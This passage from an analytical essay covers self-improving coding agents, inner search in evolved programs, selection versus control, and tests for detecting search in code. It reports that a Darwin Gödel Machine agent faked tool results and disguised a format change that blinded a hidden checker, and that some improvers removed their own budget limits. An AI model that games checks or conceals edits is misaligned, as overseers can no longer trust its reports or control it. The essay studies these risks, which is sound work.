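2. A language model examines the parent's records from the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. If the resulting child runs and can still edit code, it gets a score on the benchmark and joins the archive.

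Zhang and colleagues argue that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at step 3. The language model inside the agents never changed, and the agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Useful changes included a tool for editing individual passages of a file and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and uses another model call to choose the best. This procedure is an inner search with a model's judgement as its objective.

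Two comparisons support the argument that self-editing helped. When the initial agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, and when each new agent replaced the last without an archive, one bad edit could hold back every later agent. The gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used during the evolution, the initial agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent.

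In another experiment, an agent gamed its score. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passed tests, instead of running the tool. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix this. The initial agent's code put special markers around the record of every real tool call, and a hidden checker looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate a made-up call. The maximum score was 2.

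One agent scored 1.67 with genuine countermeasures, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its line of descent. Despite instructions not to change the markers, it had replaced them with a different log format, so the checker found nothing even though the imaginary tool calls continued. A code comment describes the edit as a move to a structured format, which a reviewer unaware of the checker might have taken for routine tidying. Hiding the checker did not prevent the gaming, but Zhang and colleagues report that it happened more often when agents could see the checking code.

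### Successors in 2026

DGM agents edit their own code, but a handwritten procedure determines what kind of improvement they look for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. Each program has one part that solves tasks and another that modifies programs, and the second part can rewrite both. On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the DGM. It also worked in areas where skill at the task doesn't help with editing code, such as predicting which research papers a conference will accept. Its accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, although it started at zero only because the initial agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

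In a robotics task, each evolved program had to write a reward function, which a reinforcement-learning algorithm then used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During evolution the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. A reward for height alone scored 0.348, and many robots trained on it only learned to stand tall. The evolved programs mostly wrote rewards that made the robot jump, and they scored 0.372. A reward that differed from the final measure therefore produced a better result than the measure itself, much as evolved proxies do in mathematical searches.

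The evolved modification procedures were also useful outside their original tasks. On grading Olympiad mathematics, the initial procedure typically produced no improvement in 50 rounds, while procedures evolved on paper review and robotics produced substantial gains. But the language models and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

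Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. A DGM agent works from one failed attempt at one task. The new system can also show it its own attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. With the same number of edits and evaluations, Liu and colleagues compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the DGM:

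| Benchmark | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolution on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The two systems differ by only three of the 60 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified subset, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent repetitions. The gap on Polyglot is much larger. Scores also depend heavily on the model. With a small open model from 2026, the initial agent already solved a larger share of its Polyglot tasks than the DGM's best agent had in 2025.

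Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, used text-based games and a single unchanging model on three levels. On the first level the model plays a game inside a scaffold, on the second it rewrites the scaffold, and on the third it rewrites the strategy for rewriting scaffolds. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning during play, so that longer reasoning could not explain the gains. The scores show progress through each game as a percentage:

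| Game | Initial scaffold | Evolved scaffold, fixed strategy | Evolved scaffold, evolving strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| NLE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Rewriting the strategy helped in the first four games but made almost no difference on held-out levels of a sixth game, BabaIsAI. In NLE, a very difficult dungeon game, the model made almost no progress at the start, so the outer search had no useful score differences to select on.

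Zhou did not allow the scaffolds to replace the model with an external search procedure, but one scaffold for BabaIsAI still acquired a standard pathfinding algorithm, breadth-first search. To find a route, the algorithm checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. The scaffold therefore contains an ordinary inner search, but a reader of the code cannot tell where the scaffold will try to go, because the language model chooses the target during play.

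### Better scaffolds or more search

An evolved scaffold can score higher just because it makes more attempts, much as an annealing program benefits from more restarts. Test-time scaling, the use of extra computation at run time, requires no evolution. The DGM's procedure of making several attempts and choosing the best is one form of it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues for comparing evolved scaffolds with simple test-time scaling under equal budgets, and for testing them on held-out tasks. According to Zhou, the paper found that evolved scaffolds may fail to beat simple test-time scaling and can overfit severely. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides each gain into overfitting, test-time scaling and a remainder that sets an upper limit on general improvement. Overfitting and test-time scaling together accounted for a large share of the gain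 in many settings. The paper also warns that held-out tests alone are not enough, which makes sense because extra attempts help on new tasks too.

These findings weaken the case that the benchmark gains reflect better design, but they don't apply equally to every result. More attempts cannot easily explain why agents from the Mendel Gödel Machine improved on SWE-bench Pro while those from the Huxley-Gödel Machine got worse, unless the Mendel agents also used more computation per task. Liu and colleagues report similar token costs for the two systems' steps during evolution, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. Whether the gains come from better design or more attempts matters less for the question of inner search, because a scaffold that wins by making and comparing more attempts is still a case of selection favouring search at run time.

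### Fixed calls and self-rewriting

A program can call a language model without ever changing its own code, and the systems above differ in what they allow a program to rewrite:

| Program | What edits it | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Guard-puzzle program | AlphaEvolve's language model | Its questions and its rule for choosing a door |
| Agent from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* | A separate meta agent | Its own workflow and the meta agent |
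| STOP improver | The previous improver | The language model and the tasks |
| DGM agent | Its parent | The archive, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
| Hyperagent | Its parent, by an editable procedure | The evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Scaffold in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* | The same model, by an editable strategy | The outermost code, the evaluation and the division of tasks |

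If the calls are fixed, anyone can list the prompts the program may send, except for the parts it fills in at run time. The replies still vary, and if the program runs code from them, its behaviour can vary widely. But the next run starts from the same source code, so a bad reply does no lasting damage unless code from that reply changes something outside the program.

Liu and colleagues point out that an erroneous or adversarial change in a self-rewriting agent can survive in later descendants, and they advise against giving such agents access to production systems without a new safety review. The agent that changed its log format shows how a bad change can survive, since its high score made it more likely to become a parent.

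After evolving agents that rewrite their own code, researchers usually pick the best one and test it with its code frozen, so the published scores apply to a program that no longer changes. The agent still has the tools it used to edit itself, and could use them again if someone gave it access to its code and the task of changing it. Zhou lists several systems that keep adapting their scaffolds during use, including Live-SWE-Agent and Continual Harness. A score from before deployment may soon be out of date for such a system, because later edits can produce a program that nobody has tested. One remedy is to test every edit before accepting it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation.

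## Whether a deployed program that searches is goal-directed

A program can search without pursuing any goal in the outside world. A circle-packing solver, for example, compares thousands of layouts but affects nothing except the numbers it returns. Conversely, a thermostat compares no alternatives, yet it holds a room near a set temperature and makes up for an open window. A separate question is whether the optimization is open-ended, meaning that nothing fixes in advance what the optimizer may consider or when it has to stop. A chess program searches and steers a real game towards a win, but its optimization is not open-ended, because it considers only legal moves and stops when the game ends.

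### Selection and control

People call both the packing solver and the thermostat optimizers. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues' work on mesa-optimizers, Demski proposes splitting the term in two.

A *selection* process can construct any candidate in its search space, get direct feedback on it and then try another. Earlier attempts do not change how good a candidate is, and only the final output matters. Demski's first example is simulated annealing. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, has sensors and actuators and gets only one attempt, in which every decision affects what it can do next.

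Optimization is easier to measure in a packing solver than in a missile. An observer can count the solver's bits of optimization by comparing its layout with random ones. For a missile, the alternatives are flights that never took place, so the answer depends on which of those flights the observer decides to count.

The definition of an optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization" covers selection but not control. Demski thinks this excludes some powerful systems. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments without comparing options, and a missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and steer using a formula.

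Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it, since it can examine millions of moves but cannot take back the one it plays. A selection process can also contain a controller. A good search algorithm has to choose which candidate to try next, and it cannot recover compute spent on a bad choice, so choosing is a control problem. The adaptive temperature in Cremer's Ramsey code, which rises when the search stalls, is a simple controller.

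An annealing routine is therefore a selection process, sometimes with a small controller inside. That controller acts only on the search itself.

Demski compares the distinction to the one between a map and the territory. A search inside a controller usually ranks plans using a model of the environment, so its plans are only as good as the model. A circle-packing solver doesn't have this limitation because the numbers it adjusts are the packing itself. But if the same annealing method plans a van's route, it finds a route that is short on its map, and the van may reach a closed bridge that the map doesn't show.

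Demski doesn't precisely define selection or control. One possible distinction is that only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. He gives natural selection as a counterexample, because the organisms it selects among all actually live. He eventually suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. This view suits deployed programs such as the van's annealing routine. The routine is a selection process when someone asks whether it found the shortest route on the map. If a company reruns it every hour and sends out vans accordingly, it is also part of a control process, because each plan changes where the vans are when the next run begins.

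### A causal test for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formally define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm will set a different price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

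Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

against 0.30 if it goes left. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left.

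Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure by pairing every variable with a *mechanism*, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism behind its position is the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter can then do the following:

1. Change one mechanism, such as the location of the cheese, hold the others fixed, give the system a chance to learn of the change, and see whether its decision rule changes.
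2. Cut the decision off from its effects and check that this response disappears. If the mouse ends up in the same square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to care where the cheese is.
3. Cut other variables off from their effects, to separate ends from means. The mouse responds to the ice only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is a means and the cheese is the end.

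A thermostat fails the test because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are frozen once training ends and are generally not agents by themselves.

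If the evaluator began to reward small circles, an evolved packing program would keep looking for large ones, but the outer search would adapt by selecting different programs. On this definition, the program together with its outer search is therefore an agent, but the program alone, once the outer search stops, is not.

The van's annealing routine is a harder case. Suppose it minimizes travel time using a stored table, and a flood slows one road. If nobody updates the table, the routine keeps recommending that road and fails the test. If someone updates the table, the route changes, and the verdict depends on how the modeller describes the table. The routine has adapted if the table counts as a mechanism linking routes to travel times, but if the table is an ordinary input, the routine has only applied the same fixed rule to new data.

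Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats this as a flaw, noting that their algorithm finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another, although the two are essentially the same causal model. It proposes a continuous measure instead, based on how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain objective. This seems more accurate than a yes-or-no answer. A long annealing run, for example, would presumably score higher than a short one, because the assumption that the routine minimizes travel time would predict its output better.

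### Evolved programs in production

Most public accounts of AlphaEvolve's deployments describe code that does not search, or give too little detail to tell.

The best-documented example is the machine-ranking function in Google's job scheduler, Borg. It had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve. According to Novikov and colleagues, the outer search scored candidate functions in a simulator built from past workloads, and the researchers then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. The function ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so it cannot send a job to an unsuitable one.

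The evolved function gives a score of $-2.2$ to a machine where the job would take 10 percent of the free processor capacity and 10 percent of the free memory. If the job would take 40 percent of the memory instead, the score is $-4.75$. Borg, not the function, compares the scores, and picking the best of 1,000 machines would amount to about 10 bits of optimization. The scheduler is thus a weak optimizer, and the evolved function supplies most of its objective, much as in FunSearch. The scheduler is also a controller, since every job it places leaves less room for the next, but the function's scores do not depend on future jobs.

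In another deployment, an evolved rule replaced a search. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Engineers can find it by trying many sizes, but they have to repeat this whenever the shapes change, which interrupts their work. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that picks a tile size for any shape, so the trials took place during evolution instead of at run time. The outer search timed candidate rules on real chips, using half of a collection of shapes from actual users, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. The rule made the operation 23 percent faster on average than the rule that experts had written, and it cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent.

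A May 2026 overview by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team also lists rules for reorganizing stored data in Google's Spanner database, policies for what to keep in a cache, and circuits for Google's chips. The database rules reduced unnecessary data writes by 20 percent. A circuit does not search for anything. It is unclear from the overview whether the database and cache rules compare options when they run.

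AlphaEvolve became available to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, list more than a dozen users, most of whom improved forecasting models, simulations or the speed of existing software. They don't say whether any of the resulting programs searches. One customer, Pebble, used AlphaEvolve to find formulas that predict the performance of graphics processors, and plans to use it continuously as new hardware appears. Such a formula does not search, but if the outer search keeps running, the formula and its design process together keep adapting. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent is then the whole arrangement, including the company's people.

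The clearest example of a deployed program that searches comes from a Polish warehouse run by the logistics company FM Logistic. The warehouse has more than 17,700 storage locations, and workers drive through it collecting goods for several orders on each tour. FM Logistic says the program has to group 16 orders so that the tours are short. With 100 orders waiting, there are more than $10^{18}$ ways to choose 16, so the program cannot try them all.

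Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026), in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*, describe what the evolved program does:

1. It looks for dense clusters of items and uses them as starting points for tours.
2. A quick filter removes orders that do not fit a tour.
3. A more exact simulation of the distance compares the best remaining candidates.
4. If the program cannot fill a truck efficiently from one starting point, it returns the orders to the pool for a later tour.

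The third step is an inner search whose objective is simulated distance. Evolution started from the company's own algorithm, which chose whatever looked best at each step, so it improved a search that people had begun. The evolved version made routes 10.4 percent more efficient, which should save more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year at full scale.

### Five limits on an inner search

Whether such a search could do anything surprising depends mostly on five properties, and a developer can ask about each of them separately.

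The *space of candidates* determines what the search can generate. A Ramsey program can generate any graph of a given size, but not a plan to buy a faster computer. The *objective* may measure a property of the candidate itself, such as the number of triangles in a graph, or the candidate's expected effects, such as the time a driver will need. *Access to the world* covers what happens to the output. A person may check it and file it away, or a machine may act on it at once. *Memory between runs* determines whether one run can build on another. *Compute* limits how much of the space the search can cover.

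| | Ramsey search | Borg scoring function | Warehouse routing | Coding scaffold with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Graphs | None; Borg supplies the machines | Groups of orders | Text, code and tool calls |
| Objective | Weighted count of violations | A score for each machine | Mainly simulated distance | Tests, prompts and a model's judgement |
| Access to the world | None; people check the graph | Influences where jobs run | Directs workers | Runs commands and edits files |
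| Memory between runs | None once people discard the program | None | Orders left in the pool | Files, notes, sometimes its own code |
| Compute | Fixed time limit | A few operations | Limit for real-time use | Budget of model calls |

How much a program searches is a poor guide to how much it affects the world. Of the three programs that don't call a language model, the Ramsey program searches by far the most and has the least effect. The Borg function doesn't search, yet it influences every job that Google's scheduler places.

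A coding scaffold differs from the others in every row. It is a controller in Demski's sense, because it may be unable to undo an action such as deleting a file. It often contains selection too, as when it writes several patches and keeps the best. It can also pass Kenton and colleagues' test during a single run, without an outer search. If a command begins to behave differently, the language model can read the error message and try another approach, even though its weights are frozen.

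None of the first three programs is open-ended, and running them longer would not make them so. With more time, the Ramsey program just tries more graphs. Changes in the other properties matter more. FM Logistic is exploring using AI to decide where to store products. A router takes the warehouse layout as given, but a program that placed the products would change the distances for every later tour. If its objective covered both today and next week, it could do better overall by accepting a worse result today for shorter routes next week.

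Memory can also let a search get around a time limit. A search that runs for one minute a day gets about six hours in a year if it saves its best result and continues from there instead of starting afresh. Search mode already works like this during evolution, when one heuristic passes its best construction to the next. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to make learned optimizers more likely in neural networks, because it gives a system more time to complete its computations. In 2019 they called a network that stores information across separate episodes completely hypothetical, but a scaffold made of ordinary software can now do this by keeping notes in a file.

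### Bostrom's warning about tools

Some writers on AI risk have hoped to avoid the dangers of goal-directed systems by building tools that only answer requests. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways a tool could cause trouble if it searches very powerfully for anything that meets a formal criterion of success. It might find a solution that meets the criterion but is nothing like what the user had in mind. Or the search might become so sophisticated that the software plans how to carry it out, for example by obtaining more computers, and so begins to behave like an agent.

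The argument about unintended solutions applies only when a criterion misses something people care about, a search is strong enough to exploit the omission, and someone or something acts on the result. Evolved programs often meet the first two conditions. AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its numerical evaluators, and in the guard puzzle it won by overriding the guards' instructions. Those results did no harm because they were mathematical objects or moves in an artificial game, and people looked at them before using them.

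The warehouse also meets the third condition, because workers follow the routes. The outer search's main criterion was the average distance per item collected. If ten items take 1,000 metres, adding a remote item that requires another 300 metres raises the average from 100 metres to 118, so a program could improve its score by never collecting remote items. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria report penalties for leaving out orders, ignoring the priority of older ones, overloading trucks, assigning a box twice and exceeding the time limit. According to trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’*, shortening routes could not be the only measure of success. So the problem Bostrom describes did arise for an ordinary routing program, in a mild form that its developers could foresee. A missed penalty would have meant late parcels, but the damage is limited because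 every answer the program can give is a way of grouping orders.

Bostrom's other argument requires a search that can plan about itself. Most evolved solvers manage their own search, for instance by raising a temperature or restarting, but they use formulas to choose among a few settings and cannot request another computer. The closest example in the evidence is the self-rewriting improvers of Zelikman and colleagues, some of which removed the limits on their budgets. They could do this because the candidates they searched over were pieces of code that included those limits. This result supports applying Bostrom's argument to searches over code that controls the search, but it gives little reason to worry about an annealing loop over graphs, however long it runs.

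*Tools versus agents* adds that a tool's plans may favour further use of the tool. A plan will work better if the AI that made it also oversees it, so the search will rank plans higher when they bring the user back for more advice. This too can happen only if the candidates differ in how much they involve using the tool. A warehouse router compares groups of orders, which don't differ in this way. A scaffold that recommends how a company should organize its work could well compare plans that do.

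### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler responded to worries like Bostrom's in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task and limited resources. A service can become extremely good at its task without acquiring aims beyond it, and a collection of services need not form a single agent with one goal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report gives the example of a superhuman Google Translate, which would capture subtleties no human translator could but would do nothing except translate.

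Drexler's argument assumes that people can divide useful work into such tasks, that optimizing a system for a task does not give it wider aims, and that people stay in charge when the services are connected. The deployed programs fit the first two assumptions well. Strong selection produced a four-term formula for scheduling and a rule for choosing tile sizes in matrix operations. The tile-size rule sped up the training of the models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, so AI improved AI although no program involved had self-improvement as its objective. Drexler expected such progress to happen in roughly this way.

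People also still connect the parts. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that a director at JetBrains, a software company that uses AlphaEvolve, says the company's engineers are responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

The third assumption can fail, as Kenton and colleagues show with a common reinforcement learning design. A *critic* predicts the reward for each possible action, and its only objective is accuracy. An *actor* picks the action with the highest prediction, and its only objective is to follow the critic. Neither part has the objective of obtaining reward, but together they choose actions that bring it. Someone who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues credit Christiano with raising this puzzle, and they resolve it by modelling either both parts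 as agents or the whole system as a single agent.

A coding scaffold consists of a language model that continues text, a tool that runs commands and a file that stores notes. Each is a limited service, but the loop that connects them can pursue a task for hours. Checking each part is therefore not enough to establish that the combination is safe. This is consistent with Drexler, who claims only that bounded services *need not* form an agent.

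Competition may also push people to make such combinations. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and better at acting, so people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. The spread of scaffolds fits this prediction, but Google's data centres are an exception so far. The scheduling formula there outperformed a policy trained by reinforcement learning, according to Novikov and colleagues. A simple rule may remain more competitive for decisions that a system makes constantly and under tight time limits.

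### Restricted tasks and real-world objectives

Hubinger and colleagues cite Drexler's proposal as a possible way to prevent mesa-optimizers. They expect varied tasks to favour systems that search, so they suggest training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything.

A narrow task does not prevent an evolved program from running its own search, but it usually keeps the search's candidates and objective narrow. Packing 26 circles is a very narrow task, yet the winning programs search, because a language model can easily add a search loop. Their objectives apply only to circles.

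Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures both "generalize to the real world". A Ramsey program that uses annealing has an extremely general search procedure, since the same acceptance rule works for graphs, timetables and delivery routes. But its objective is not general, because its energy function counts cliques and independent sets in a graph. To use the program on anything else, a person would have to write a new objective and a new way of representing candidates, and then connect the output to something that acts on it.

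The warehouse program is an intermediate case. Its distances describe a real building, so its objective refers to the world through a map, but its search procedure can only group orders. In a scaffold, both the objective and the search procedure can be general, because a language model can evaluate almost any situation that a person can describe in words, and tools let it act on the result. Hubinger and colleagues' concern therefore applies to evolved programs mainly where a language model supplies the candidates or the objective.

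They also suspect that tasks involving people make mesa-optimization more likely, because a system that can reason about human choices may reuse the same machinery to make its own. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that the chemical company BASF used AlphaEvolve to build a model of its supply network that copies its planners' decisions. This model would be a natural place to look for the effect, but their account doesn't show whether it searches or has learned rules that match the planners' habits.

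In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that their ultimate worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The cases here give some reason to doubt both. The Ramsey program searches intensely but has no objective about the outside world, so search is not sufficient for a real-world goal. Demski argues that a controller could be badly misaligned without any internal search, although it would not explicitly plan to deceive anyone. The Borg function is far too simple to be such a controller, but a mistake in its formula could still waste capacity in data centres around the world, and a check for search loops would not find it.

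## Detecting search in generated code

A developer can look for an inner search by reading an evolved program, running it under controlled changes, or asking a language model to classify it. Rice's theorem, from 1951, implies that no method can be right about every possible program.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property (Rice's theorem). A property such as "returns 0 for every input" is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

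The proof shows that such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible. Suppose a procedure could decide whether a program returns a valid packing of 26 circles:

1. Take any program $a$ and any input $i$.
2. Write a new program $t$ that first runs $a$ on $i$ and then returns a stored, valid packing.
3. If $a$ stops, $t$ returns the packing. If $a$ runs forever, $t$ returns nothing.
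4. The verdict on $t$ therefore settles whether $a$ stops on $i$, which no procedure can do for all programs.

Rice's theorem does not directly apply to whether a program searches, because a program that stores a packing and one that finds the same packing by annealing compute the same thing. Hubinger and colleagues treat being an optimizer as a property of a system's internal structure rather than its inputs and outputs. A similar proof still shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever reach its search loop. If $t$ runs a search loop in step 2 instead of returning a stored packing, it reaches the loop only if $a$ stops.

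Later work extends Rice's theorem from what programs compute to how they compute it. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, showed that no procedure can decide whether a program's running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice Theorems for Abstract Program Semantics*, covered a wider class of properties. They also proved that any test that always gives an answer and never misses a program with such a property must wrongly flag infinitely many programs without it. Their results hold only for properties that meet certain formal conditions. Nobody can check whether "is an optimizer" meets them, because it has no precise general definition. The lack of a definition would remain a problem even if every property of programs were decidable.

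These results still allow useful partial tests. A test can be right about most of the programs people write, answer "unknown" in hard cases, or make errors in only one direction. The proofs also rely on programs that may run forever, whereas evolved programs usually have a time limit. A developer can find out whether $t$ reaches its loop within 1,000 seconds by running it for 1,000 seconds, but the answer holds only for that input, time limit and sequence of random numbers.

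Termination is an example of an undecidable question on which partial tests can do well. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software-verification contest and asked whether each one always stops. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for the others. It was much worse at proving its answers. For programs it correctly said might not stop, it also had to describe an endless path through the code, and a checking tool accepted only 41 percent of these descriptions. The models also did worse on longer programs.

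### Signs in the source code

The program below packs 26 circles in a unit square. It is program C from the earlier example with simulated annealing added. The function `score` uses linear programming to find the largest sum of radii for a given set of centres.

```
 1  import linear_programming
 2  function pack(seconds):
 3      current = 26 random centres
 4      best = current
 5      T = 0.05
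 6      while time_used() < seconds:
 7          new = current with one centre moved at random
 8          gain = score(new) - score(current)
 9          if gain > 0 or random() < exp(gain / T):
10              current = new
11          if score(current) > score(best):
12              best = current
13          T = 0.9999 * T
14      return best
```

It contains all the usual signs of search, but each of them can also mislead:

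| Sign | Lines | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported solver | 1 | An import that the program never uses | A search written out by hand |
| Loop that compares candidates and keeps the best | 6–12 | A loop that finds the highest temperature in a weather record | A search that runs inside a library call |
| Random proposals | 7 | A simulation of traffic | Gradient descent, or a scan of every option |
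| Temperature or step size | 5, 9, 13 | A model of a cooling engine | Hill-climbing that tries every small change |
| Calls to a scoring function | 8, 11 | A program that scores its one answer to report the result | A search with the formula written into the loop |

Real programs often show several signs together. For example, an edit from Pelleriti and colleagues filled a nearly empty file with a gradient-based program that imports JAX and Optax, defines a class called `AutocorrelationOptimizer`, and sets a `learning_rate` and a number of steps. The Optax import is strong evidence of optimization because Optax is a library of gradient-based optimizers, while JAX is a general library for numerical computing and proves little by itself. Sometimes the name of a method is enough, as with L-BFGS-B, the standard gradient-based solver in the initial program of *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for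 Circle Packing*.

Tracing how values move through the code is safer than relying on comments and variable names. In *Escher-Loop*, for example, the annealing program is labeled "Constructor-based". In `pack`, lines 9 and 11 use the results of `score` in comparisons that decide which layout is kept, and line 14 returns that layout. If line 14 returned a stored layout instead, all five signs would still be present, but the search would have no effect on the output.

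### Tests that run the program

The most direct test is to count the candidates a program evaluates. A developer can do this by wrapping `score` in a counter that also records its inputs. In 10,000 steps, `pack` calls `score` 40,000 times but scores at most 10,001 different layouts, because it keeps rescoring the current and best ones. The number of different candidates is a better measure than the number of calls.

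*RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of search methods for geometry problems, has a counter of this kind. A fixed wrapper limits each evolved program to 1,000 calls to a supplied routine per evaluation. Only four functions can evolve, and the code that counts the calls is not among them. The initial program returns no candidates, so any heuristic in a later program comes from evolution. In general, though, a counter on a supplied function misses any candidates that a program scores with its own code.

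Another test is to vary the time limit. If `pack` runs for 1, 10 and 100 seconds, its average score over many random starts should rise and then level off. A program with a stored layout scores the same every time. This test misses searches that stop after a fixed number of steps and searches that have already converged. After 100,000 steps, the temperature in `pack` is about two millionths, and more time may not improve the score. The test also gives false positives. A program that estimates an area by averaging random points becomes more accurate with time, but it never compares candidates.

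For programs with a fixed number of steps, the developer has to change the number in the code. Pelleriti and colleagues automated this kind of change for their tuning experiment. The language model picks constants and quotes the line that contains each one. A script then checks the quotes against the source and moves the constants into a parameter block at the top of the file.

Replacing the scoring function tests whether a program's output depends on the objective. If `score` returned the distance between the two closest centres instead of the sum of the radii, `pack` would spread the centres out evenly. Programs A and B, which use a stored layout and a formula, would return the same circles as before. The test can fail if other parts of a program are specific to the old objective. For example, a handwritten gradient used to propose moves would still point towards the old objective.

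The last test is to remove the comparisons, and `pack` has two. If only line 9 is changed, so that it accepts every move, the program moves at random but still returns the best layout it has seen. If only line 12 is changed, so that it runs every time, the program still anneals but returns its latest layout. `score` stops influencing which centres the program returns only when both changes are made.

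A large fall in quality after this change shows that the program depended on its search. If quality stays the same, the program may still search, but its search didn't matter. AlphaEvolve's $R(4,4)$ program does search, but its annealing cannot succeed, so removing the comparisons would hardly affect its score.

### Boundary cases

Some ordinary algorithms give mixed results on these tests:

| Program | Signs in the code | More time | New objective | Does it optimize? |
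|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route by road length | Keeps the shorter of two routes | No change | Route changes | Yes |
| Binary search in a sorted list | Loop with comparisons | No change | No objective to replace | No |
| Solver for linear equations | Imported solver | No change | No objective to replace | No |
| Solver for linear programs | Imported solver | No change | Solution changes | Yes |
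| Precomputed table | None | No change | No change | No |

A shortest-route algorithm such as Dijkstra's stores the shortest distance found so far to each junction and updates it when it finds a shorter route. The time test misses this optimizer because the algorithm stops once it has proved that its route is the shortest. Breadth-first search is harder to classify. It plainly searches, but it visits squares in order of distance, so it never compares the lengths of two routes. The goal of a short route appears nowhere in its code, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective.

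Binary search finds one entry among a million in about 20 steps by repeatedly discarding half the list. A measure that counts only how fast a program eliminates candidates would give it 20 bits of optimization power, even though no entry is better than another and the algorithm only locates the one that matches. The same loop becomes an optimizer if it looks for the largest radius at which a circle still fits into a gap.

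Solvers for linear equations and solvers for linear programs are easy to confuse because both often come from the same library. A solver for linear equations can calculate its answer by elimination, without considering alternatives. The simplex method for linear programs moves from one feasible solution to a better one until it can't improve further. If the linear programming routine in `pack` uses this method, `pack` contains two searches, one for centres in the outer loop and one for radii in `score`. Removing the comparisons in lines 9 and 11 doesn't affect the search for radii.

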